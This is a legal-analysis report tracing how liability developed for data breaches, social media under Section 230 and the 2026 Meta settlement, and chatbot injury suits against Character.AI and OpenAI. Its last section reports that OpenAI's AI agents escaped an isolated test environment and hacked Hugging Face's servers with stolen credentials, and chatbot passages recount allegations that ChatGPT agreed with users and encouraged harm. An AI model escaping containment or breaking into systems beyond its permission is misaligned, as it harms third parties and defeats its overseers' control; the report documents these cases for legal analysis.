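The odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company offered free credit monitoring. Defendants settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when a judge had certified a class. Dark Reading's *Data Breach Lawsuits Less Likely In Hacks* reports that only stolen financial information and dates of birth made a suit more likely, while medical and credit card data made no difference.

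These are correlations. A company that offers monitoring may have handled the breach better in other ways, so the offer itself may not have prevented suits. The study also ended before *Remijas*, in which an offer of monitoring helped the plaintiffs.

Breach suits have since become far more common. The law firm Duane Morris counted about 1,500 data breach class actions filed in 2024. That count is not directly comparable with a sample of federal suits from the 2000s, but the gap is too large for differences in method to explain. The growth continued after *TransUnion*, which defense lawyers had expected to limit breach class actions. In the 2010s, the blog TeachPrivacy had already noted that people kept suing even though most courts dismissed breach claims for lack of harm. They probably did so because even a small chance of certifying a class of millions gives both sides a reason to settle.

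### Effects on security

Notification laws probably did some good. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after they passed such laws and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. This reduction cannot be credited to liability alone, because disclosure exposes a company to suits but also can damage its reputation and lets people protect themselves.

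Settlements provide more direct evidence that liability changes what companies do. Equifax's settlement required it to commit $1 billion to security, and ChoicePoint had to accept outside security audits every two years for 20 years. But Equifax would surely have spent some of that money anyway after such a public failure, and spending more on security does not guarantee fewer breaches.

Liability can also make companies learn less from an attack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who work on breaches, including lawyers, insurers and investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that companies often let lawyers direct the investigation to keep its findings from plaintiffs. The lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a full report or any recommendations, which made it harder for the company's own engineers to fix the problem.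 Medical device manufacturers behave similarly when they delay a redesign during a lawsuit.

### Why software makers rarely paid

Hackers entered Equifax's systems through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program for building websites. The nonprofit foundation behind it had released a fix in March 2017, about two months before the attackers began taking data. Equifax had failed to install it, so the company was easy to blame. But software makers usually escape liability even when no fix existed at the time of the attack.

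Contracts are the main reason. Software licenses commonly disclaim any promise that the program works properly and limit damages to the price the customer paid. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company had submitted a bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug that the maker of its bidding software already knew about. Washington's supreme court still enforced the license, which limited damages to the price of the software.

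A breach victim never agreed to the software maker's license, but she would still have difficulty suing the maker. She has no contract with it, and tort law often refuses to compensate purely financial losses from a defective product. The maker can also blame the criminals or the company that ran the program. By contrast, the company that held her data collected it from her or about her, may have promised to protect it, and had to send her a letter admitting the breach. Notification laws direct victims toward the data holder, and victims may never learn whose software failed.

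Plaintiffs have begun to sue software makers anyway. In a case over a breach of Accellion's file transfer software, a California judge certified a class only for nominal damages, a token sum, and refused to expand the class, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*. Victims of the 2023 attack on a similar program, MOVEit, have sued both its maker, Progress Software, and companies that used it.

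Buick, as the manufacturer of the car, was liable for a defective wheel it had bought from another company. In data breaches, by contrast, liability mostly fell on the company that used the software rather than the one that made it. An AI developer that supplies a model to other businesses can use contract terms similar to those of software makers, so their record is a better guide to its position than the record of the companies that lost the data.

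### Settlement without a settled rule

Companies routinely settle data breach suits, but the liability rule remains unresolved because they still contest it. They typically challenge standing first and negotiate if they lose. Elephant Insurance won in the trial court, lost part of the appeal and asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that lower courts "have yet to settle on a consistent standard" (quoted in Mealey's, *Insurer Urges High Court To Resolve Circuit Split Over Data Breach Standing*, 2026). The parties then settled, and the Court dismissed the petition at their joint request in May 2026 (Mealey's, *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision*, 2026).

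Settlements like this one help keep the rule unsettled because they remove the cases in which a higher court might decide it. Both sides can accept this, since the company pays a few dollars per victim and avoids the risk of a huge judgment, while the plaintiffs' lawyers avoid the risk of a ruling that would end most breach suits.

Companies began connecting large stores of customer records to the internet in the mid-1990s, so 1995 is a reasonable date for wide deployment. The lags measured from 2003 show how quickly liability law developed once people could learn of breaches.

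| Milestone | Date | Years from 1995 | Years from 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suit | 2005 at the latest, over ChoicePoint | 10 at most | 2 at most |
| First lasting ruling for plaintiffs | 2011, *Hannaford*, for the cost of precautions; 2018, *Dittman*, for a duty of care | 16; 23 | 8; 15 |
| Mass claims | 2007, grouping of the TJX suits | 12 | 4 |
| Settled rule | None by December 2026 | more than 31 | more than 23 |
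| Design response | 2019 at the latest, Equifax's security spending | 24 at most | 16 at most |

These dates all apply to companies that held the data. Mass claims came four years before *Hannaford*, the reverse of the order for asbestos, because a company could alert millions of people at once to a possible claim with a single notification letter.

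## Social media, from Section 230 to the Meta settlement

Social media companies, unlike companies that lost their customers' data, had special immunity from injury suits. In 1996, eight years before Facebook launched, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. For the next 25 years, most people who sued a website over an injury lost because of the law. Plaintiffs began to win once they sued over the design of the apps instead of the posts. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay nearly every state and to limit teenagers' time on both apps.

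### Section 230 and *Zeran*

A newspaper that prints a libelous letter is liable much as if it had written the letter, while a bookshop is usually liable for a libelous book only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the book contained. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability because it did not review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy like a newspaper, partly because Prodigy removed offensive posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving everything up.

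Congress wanted to remove that incentive. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The statute does not cover a company's own statements, so it may not cover what a chatbot writes.

The first appeals court to interpret Section 230 read it broadly. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The ads gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but more ads appeared. He argued that the statute protected AOL only from liability as a publisher, and that AOL could still be liable like the bookshop because he had told it about the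 ads.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument, treating a distributor as one kind of publisher. It reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had read the statute more broadly than its text supports. By then, courts across the country had followed *Zeran* for two decades.

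Courts applied Section 230 even to complaints about safety features. In 2006 the mother of a 14-year-old girl sued MySpace, then the largest social network. The girl had joined at 13 by claiming to be 18, and a 19-year-old man she met through the site had sexually assaulted her. Her mother argued that MySpace should have checked ages. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), the Fifth Circuit held that the claim was really about MySpace publishing messages between users, so Section 230 barred it.

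### Suing over the design of the app

In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's speed filter, which printed the user's current speed on a photo or video. Their parents sued Snap, the app's maker, alleging that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100, and that Snap knew people were driving dangerously to do it.

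The trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The court asked what Snap would have had to do to avoid liability. A publisher's duties concern reviewing, editing and removing other people's material. The parents relied instead on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which Snap could have met by removing the filter without touching any user's post. The parents still had to prove negligence and causation, but other plaintiffs could learn from the ruling how to write a complaint that Section 230 would not defeat.

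Four months later, *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure described girls who already had such issues, and that on eleven other problems, including loneliness, more of the girls struggling with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The research was evidence of what the company knew, regardless of what it proved about teenagers, and such knowledge matters in both negligence and deception cases. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' investigation of Meta to these reports.

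In October 2022 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the federal suits against Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google's YouTube to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. A judge in Los Angeles oversaw a parallel group of state-court cases. The plaintiffs included teenagers, parents, and school districts seeking compensation for the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in the Oakland court in 2023, and other states sued in their own courts.

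### Which features plaintiffs could sue over

The companies argued that Section 230 barred all the claims because the apps do little except publish what users post. The plaintiffs argued that Section 230 didn't apply because they were suing over the apps' design. In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions and asked, for each app feature, whether fixing the alleged defect would force the company to publish less of its users' material.

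Section 230 barred plaintiffs from suing over the lack of a compulsory time limit, because such a limit would reduce what a company publishes. For the same reason, it barred claims over endless feeds and over recommending children's accounts to adult strangers. Plaintiffs could sue over the lack of optional tools for limiting their own use, such as timers, because a company could still show everything to users who chose to stay. They could also sue over weak parental controls, poor age checks, filters that alter a user's appearance, and accounts that are hard to delete. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred claims over how often the companies sent their own notifications.

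This distinction is workable but rather artificial. An endless feed and the lack of a timer probably both keep the same teenager awake, and it is hard to tell which caused the harm.

In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the apps were not products and dismissed the strict products liability claims, but she let the negligence claims continue. A month later, in Oakland, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that some individual features were enough like products for products liability to apply.

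Accusing Meta of lying about its apps gave the states another way around Section 230, because a company's own public statements are not information provided by someone else. In a 2024 order published by FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fit readily within state laws against deceptive practices. She dismissed some of the states' other claims.

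*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) challenged Section 230's protection for recommendations, which the Oakland ruling had left in place. Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Eight weeks before the decision, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned from this that if TikTok's recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 does not protect them.

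Companies had used the free speech argument to resist regulation, and the Third Circuit used it against them. Other appeals courts have not agreed. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that choosing which posts to show is part of publishing them, so Section 230 still applies. The Supreme Court resolved a case about recommendations, *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), without deciding whether Section 230 protects them.

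### Whether social media causes the harm

Researchers still dispute how much social media harms teenagers, whereas they agree that asbestos causes asbestosis. Depression among American teenagers rose sharply from about 2012, as smartphones became common. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are the main cause. In a review for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers objected that most of the studies find only correlations, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more.

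The correlations are also small. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This average covers television and games as well as social media, and it could hide serious harm to a minority.

Better evidence of causation comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), compared the change in students' answers to health surveys after Facebook reached their college with the change at colleges it had not yet reached. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The students seemed to suffer from comparing themselves with others. The study's design deals well with the problem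 that unhappy people may seek out social media, but its subjects were adults using a far simpler website than today's Instagram.

In 2023 a National Academies committee concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. A modest average effect, with much worse effects on some teenagers, would be consistent with that conclusion. That pattern would make a general rule hard to write, because a feature that harms some teenagers may be harmless to most users.

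The dispute affects some plaintiffs more than others. A teenager who sues for negligence must prove that the app contributed to her own illness, and the defense can blame her family, her school or the pandemic. A state suing over deception must prove that Meta misled the public, but it can collect a penalty for each violation without showing that any particular child became ill.

### The trials of 2026

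Two juries ruled against social media companies within two days. On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, a category that also covers air pollution. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Meta threatened in April to withdraw its apps from the state rather than comply with the court's order.

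On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The award was $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta has appealed and disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

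The award was trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar suits were pending. The two verdicts also showed that plaintiffs could win by arguing either deception or negligent design. The verdicts count for less in the milestones because an appeals court could still reverse them.

The 29 states' case was next. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in June 2026 to decide it without a trial because the parties disputed the facts about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13. She did rule that if the federal children's privacy law applied, Meta had not followed it. That law requires websites to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from younger children.

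California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on August 18, seeking roughly $200 billion. Meta had warned in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had consistently put profits ahead of safety. The head of Instagram had begun to defend its record, and jurors were expecting to hear from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, when the parties settled on August 26.

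### What Meta agreed to pay

News reports gave two totals for the settlement, $17.1 billion and $18 billion, because only the larger one includes Texas. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories made one agreement, worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas made a parallel agreement, which it valued at more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) combined the two in its announcement, for a total of about $18 billion and 52 attorneys general. Meta's list includes every state except Florida and New Mexico.

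Both totals include money that the states may never receive. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* divides the main agreement into at least $12.1 billion and another $5 billion that depends on Meta's competitors. Meta divides its own total the same way, so subtracting the main agreement's amounts from Meta's gives an estimate for Texas.

| | Guaranteed | Conditional | Total |
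|---|---|---|---|
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | $12.1 billion | $5.0 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Texas, by subtraction | about $0.6 billion | about $0.3 billion | about $0.9 billion |
| Meta's total | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18.0 billion |

The estimate for Texas is slightly below the figure Texas announced, probably because of rounding. Meta will pay in annual installments over ten years, so the guaranteed part averages about $1.3 billion a year, compared with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

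Meta owes the conditional part only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and each pay the states an amount equal to Meta's conditional share, about $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's conditional money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If both companies joined, the states would receive nearly $29 billion from the three of them.

Meta does not seem to expect this soon. It told investors it would record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement, less than the guaranteed payments alone.

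### What changes for teenagers

The agreement applies to users under 18 in the participating states and territories. They may spend up to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift the limit. The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reports that messaging and watching long videos do not count toward the two hours. Both apps are blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m. Push notifications stop during school hours, except for direct messages and security alerts. A prompt also interrupts users after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

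For teenagers, Meta must also hide like counts by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup. Teenagers can choose a feed not personalized by an algorithm and can turn off autoplay. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set degree of accuracy.

Most of the settlement's terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the nighttime block last only five unless competitors accept equivalent rules. If they do, both restrictions also last ten years, the limit falls to one hour per app, and the block lengthens to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists Snap among the competitors that must accept, whereas Meta mentions only YouTube and TikTok.

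An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years, with access to Meta's data, internal documents and staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The states will get the full reports and the public will get summaries.

The states obtained the daily limit and the nighttime block by agreement, although Judge Gonzalez Rogers had held in 2023 that private plaintiffs could not sue over the absence of either. Section 230 would probably have stopped a jury from requiring them. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports a related criticism, that a legislature could not constitutionally impose some of the settlement's terms. If so, the threat of penalties for deception made Meta accept rules that neither a statute nor a design claim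 could have forced on it.

Other critics think Meta gave up too little. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said his state had won stronger protections in court, including a ban on sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. The advocacy group Fairplay was disappointed that recommendation algorithms stay on by default, and Jennifer King of Stanford noted that feeds can still scroll endlessly. Florida's attorney general called the deal a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*).

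### After the settlement

Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment on the day she received it. The Daily Journal reports that she worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents cannot supervise them. She also doubted that the conditional payments would come due, since YouTube and TikTok were not parties to the case. The lawyers answered that states were already suing those companies or considering laws with similar requirements. The judge decided not to prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

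YouTube and TikTok have reasons to hold out. Joining would cost each of them $5.3 billion before any jury had ruled for a state against them, and Meta would benefit if its competitors were under the same limits. Calvert sees the offer as a way for them to avoid later suits, so its appeal depends on how threatening those suits are. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas expected to take TikTok to trial in the fall.

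PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes, which puts the deadline in late February 2027. Nobody can yet know whether teenagers will use the apps less or instead enter a false age or move to TikTok.

Individuals and school districts can continue their private suits despite the settlement, as Bansal and Hendrix note. Meta had already settled one of the school cases in May 2026, the one brought by Breathitt County, Kentucky, according to the anonymous litigation record *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*. Later that year, CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* described the start of another trial, over features such as endless scrolling.

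### Lags from 2004

Facebook launched in 2004, which serves here as the date of wide deployment.

| Milestone | Date | Years from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| First suit | 2006 at the latest, *Doe v. MySpace* | about 2 at most |
| First lasting ruling for plaintiffs | 2021, *Lemmon* | 17 |
| Mass claims | 2022, grouping of the federal suits | 18 |
| Settled rule | None by December 2026 | more than 22 |
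| Design response | 2021, removal of Snapchat's speed filter; 2026, Meta settlement | 17; 22 |

The starting date is early, because Facebook at first admitted only college students. Instagram, the subject of the most damaging research, launched in 2010. *Lemmon* came 11 years after that launch, and the settlement came 16 years after it.

Section 230 probably caused most of the delay before 2021. The MySpace suit came a little over two years after Facebook's launch and raised the same complaint about age checks that Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed in 2023. Between the two cases, Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018 but left the core immunity unchanged, while courts changed how they interpreted it. After *Lemmon* and the leaked research gave plaintiffs a legal theory and evidence, mass claims followed within about a year and the settlement within five.

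The two design responses differ in how clearly liability caused them. Snap removed the speed filter in June 2021, a month after the ruling, but said that hardly anyone used it. Meta's new limits are part of a court judgment, so their link to liability is documented. The prospect of legislation may also have contributed, since James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited both the trial evidence and a pending California bill. Meta had already introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024, while the suits were pending, but it is impossible to say how much the suits influenced that change.

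The liability rule is still undecided. Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations, and the judges in Oakland and Los Angeles disagreed about whether an app is a product. The appeal from the Los Angeles verdict could resolve some of these questions for California. The settlement resolves none of them, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing and the agreement states that it sets no standard of care outside the participating states and territories.

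## Lawsuits over harm from AI since 2022

Some of the lawyers who sued Meta over teenagers' mental health have since sued chatbot companies, using much the same arguments about design. This report measures how long the law takes to form in these suits from the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By August 2025 OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users, according to the plaintiffs' memorandum in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a proceeding in the Superior Court of California. Four years after the release, judges have let several suits go ahead and companies have settled some of them, but no jury has decided whether a chatbot's maker must pay for a user's death or illness.

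### False statements about people

The first suit over ChatGPT's output came within seven months of its release. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023 after ChatGPT, summarizing a legal complaint for a journalist, falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the summary and OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes.

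Google has done worse so far in a similar case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false sexual assault accusations against him and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge ruled on July 24, 2026 that the suit could proceed. Defamation law does not help most injured users, though, because it covers false statements about a person, and users are usually harmed by what a chatbot writes to them.

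### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people message chatbots that play characters, and Setzer wrote mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, quit his school basketball team and began seeing a therapist, who did not know about the app. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

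His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. Google had employed the founders, supplied the company's computing power and later licensed its model in a $2.7 billion deal. The plaintiffs' memorandum in the California proceeding describes her suit as the first in the country to blame an AI company for a death.

The company compared the case with earlier suits over films, music and video games, which courts had dismissed on free speech grounds. It also argued that products liability does not cover services or ideas, and that it had owed Setzer no legal duty. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes these arguments at length. Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando rejected most of them in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), though she had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations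 were true.

Conway noted that courts usually refuse to treat words and ideas as products but may treat the thing that delivers them as one. She therefore let Garcia bring products liability claims over defects in the app, including weak age checks, no way to exclude indecent content, and programming that made characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Garcia could not bring such claims over the ideas the characters expressed.

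Judge Gonzalez Rogers had sorted the features of social media apps in much the same way, and Conway cited her ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) points out that plaintiffs can use this approach without first showing that software in general is a product. But the approach is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Instagram. Instagram's age checks are separate from its users' posts, whereas a single model produces both a character's humanlike manner and its words about suicide. A defendant can therefore describe many design claims as complaints about content.

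Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI model selects which posts to remove.

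Free speech advocates criticized this part of the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the civil liberties group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that it "misses the mark". They have a point, since the First Amendment protects the right to read as well as the right to write. Conway left open for later in the case whether chatbot output is speech. If another court decides that it is, claims over what a chatbot wrote will be more likely to fail than claims over age checks.

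Whether the defendants owed a duty of care was an easier question. In Florida, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the danger, partly because Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Conway held that releasing the app to the public was enough to create a duty.

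The court had scheduled a trial for November 2026, but in January the defendants settled Garcia's suit and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The court filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The settlement also ended any chance of an appeal. No higher court had reviewed Conway's ruling, because a federal defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. Other judges are therefore free to ignore the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman, who is skeptical of these suits, predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that it would encourage lawyers to file more.

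### *Raine* and the suits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, claiming wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI already had a safer design, because it blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have cut off conversations about self-harm in the same way.

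OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that Raine had suffered suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed misuse, because its terms did not allow minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The messages directing him to seek help could support either side, since a jury might see them as a safeguard that worked or as evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

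Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner, its habit of agreeing with users and its prompts to keep talking. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits before one California judge under the state's equivalent of multidistrict litigation (MDL). OpenAI supported the grouping and Raine's father opposed it. The order halted every case, including the oldest, until a new judge took over. The halt covered disputes over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, so it also postponed a California ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

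The number of suits kept growing. In July 2026 plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon grow to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). One firm leading the litigation counted 19 suits in the coordinated proceeding itself (*Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says he had no history of mental illness. If that is true, OpenAI could not easily attribute his death to an earlier illness, the argument it made in *Raine*.

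Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for bad medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs. Causation may be easier to prove in these cases than in the suicide cases, because a doctor can compare specific written advice with what happened to the patient.

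None of the ChatGPT injury suits had reached a verdict by early December 2026. At the July hearing, the judge was still deciding how the coordinated cases should proceed, and Swift reported that they could last for years. Press coverage gave no trial date.

### Crimes that users commit

OpenAI has a better argument that it owes no duty when a user hurts somebody else. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and a plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim argues that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

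Courts can find that a crime was foreseeable, as in the *Dittman* ruling on stolen employee data. Unlike a gun maker, OpenAI can have a record of what the user typed, so the dispute may depend on what its systems detected before the attack and whether anyone at the company saw it.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and both estates have filed suits that blame ChatGPT. Her estate's case is part of the California proceeding, while his is in federal court. On April 13, 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case to wait for the California one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural, but it means plaintiffs could get a decision from either court.

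### Section 230 and chatbots

Section 230 delayed liability for social media by many years, but it will probably delay liability for chatbots much less, because they compose their own replies. OpenAI raised the defense in *Raine*, but Character Technologies did not rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether Section 230 applied to AI-generated content, and unlikely in some cases.

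Some of the closest rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (2026), victims of a stock fraud alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped a fraudulent advertiser write its ads. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 did not cover that help. On the same day, the judge dismissed a companion case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithm had promoted such ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites another case from the same court, in which a website kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. These decisions suggest that Section 230 still applies when a model selects or removes other people's material, but not when the model writes the material.

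*Garcia*, the leading chatbot ruling, was not decided on Section 230 grounds. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), by Stan, therefore goes too far in reporting that courts have rejected the Section 230 defense for chatbots.

Companies in the western states also lost a procedural advantage in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* criticizes the decision for removing the statute's main benefit, the early dismissal of weak cases. The ruling also makes it harder for a company to appeal before trial. A chatbot developer that raises Section 230 may therefore have to go through discovery, which is costly even if the developer eventually wins.

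### Suits by the states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Stan reports that the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when it knew they were not. They cite its age ratings, its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and warnings from whistleblowers. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

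Both charges follow the states' case against Meta, and the deception charge again largely avoids Section 230 and the need to prove that the product caused a particular death. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. Nine state courts, including Florida's, may now rule differently on similar allegations.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over harm to Hugging Face, an AI company that was not OpenAI's customer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state alleges deception and a public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make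 the company give up profits from the risky ones.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That objection may help California show that the attack was foreseeable, because the whole industry knew of the danger. But it could help OpenAI defend against the negligence claim if OpenAI took the same precautions as other careful developers. The nuisance claim is less certain. New Mexico won a nuisance claim against Meta in August, but that case concerned effects on many of the state's residents, whereas California relies heavily on the risk of future attacks.

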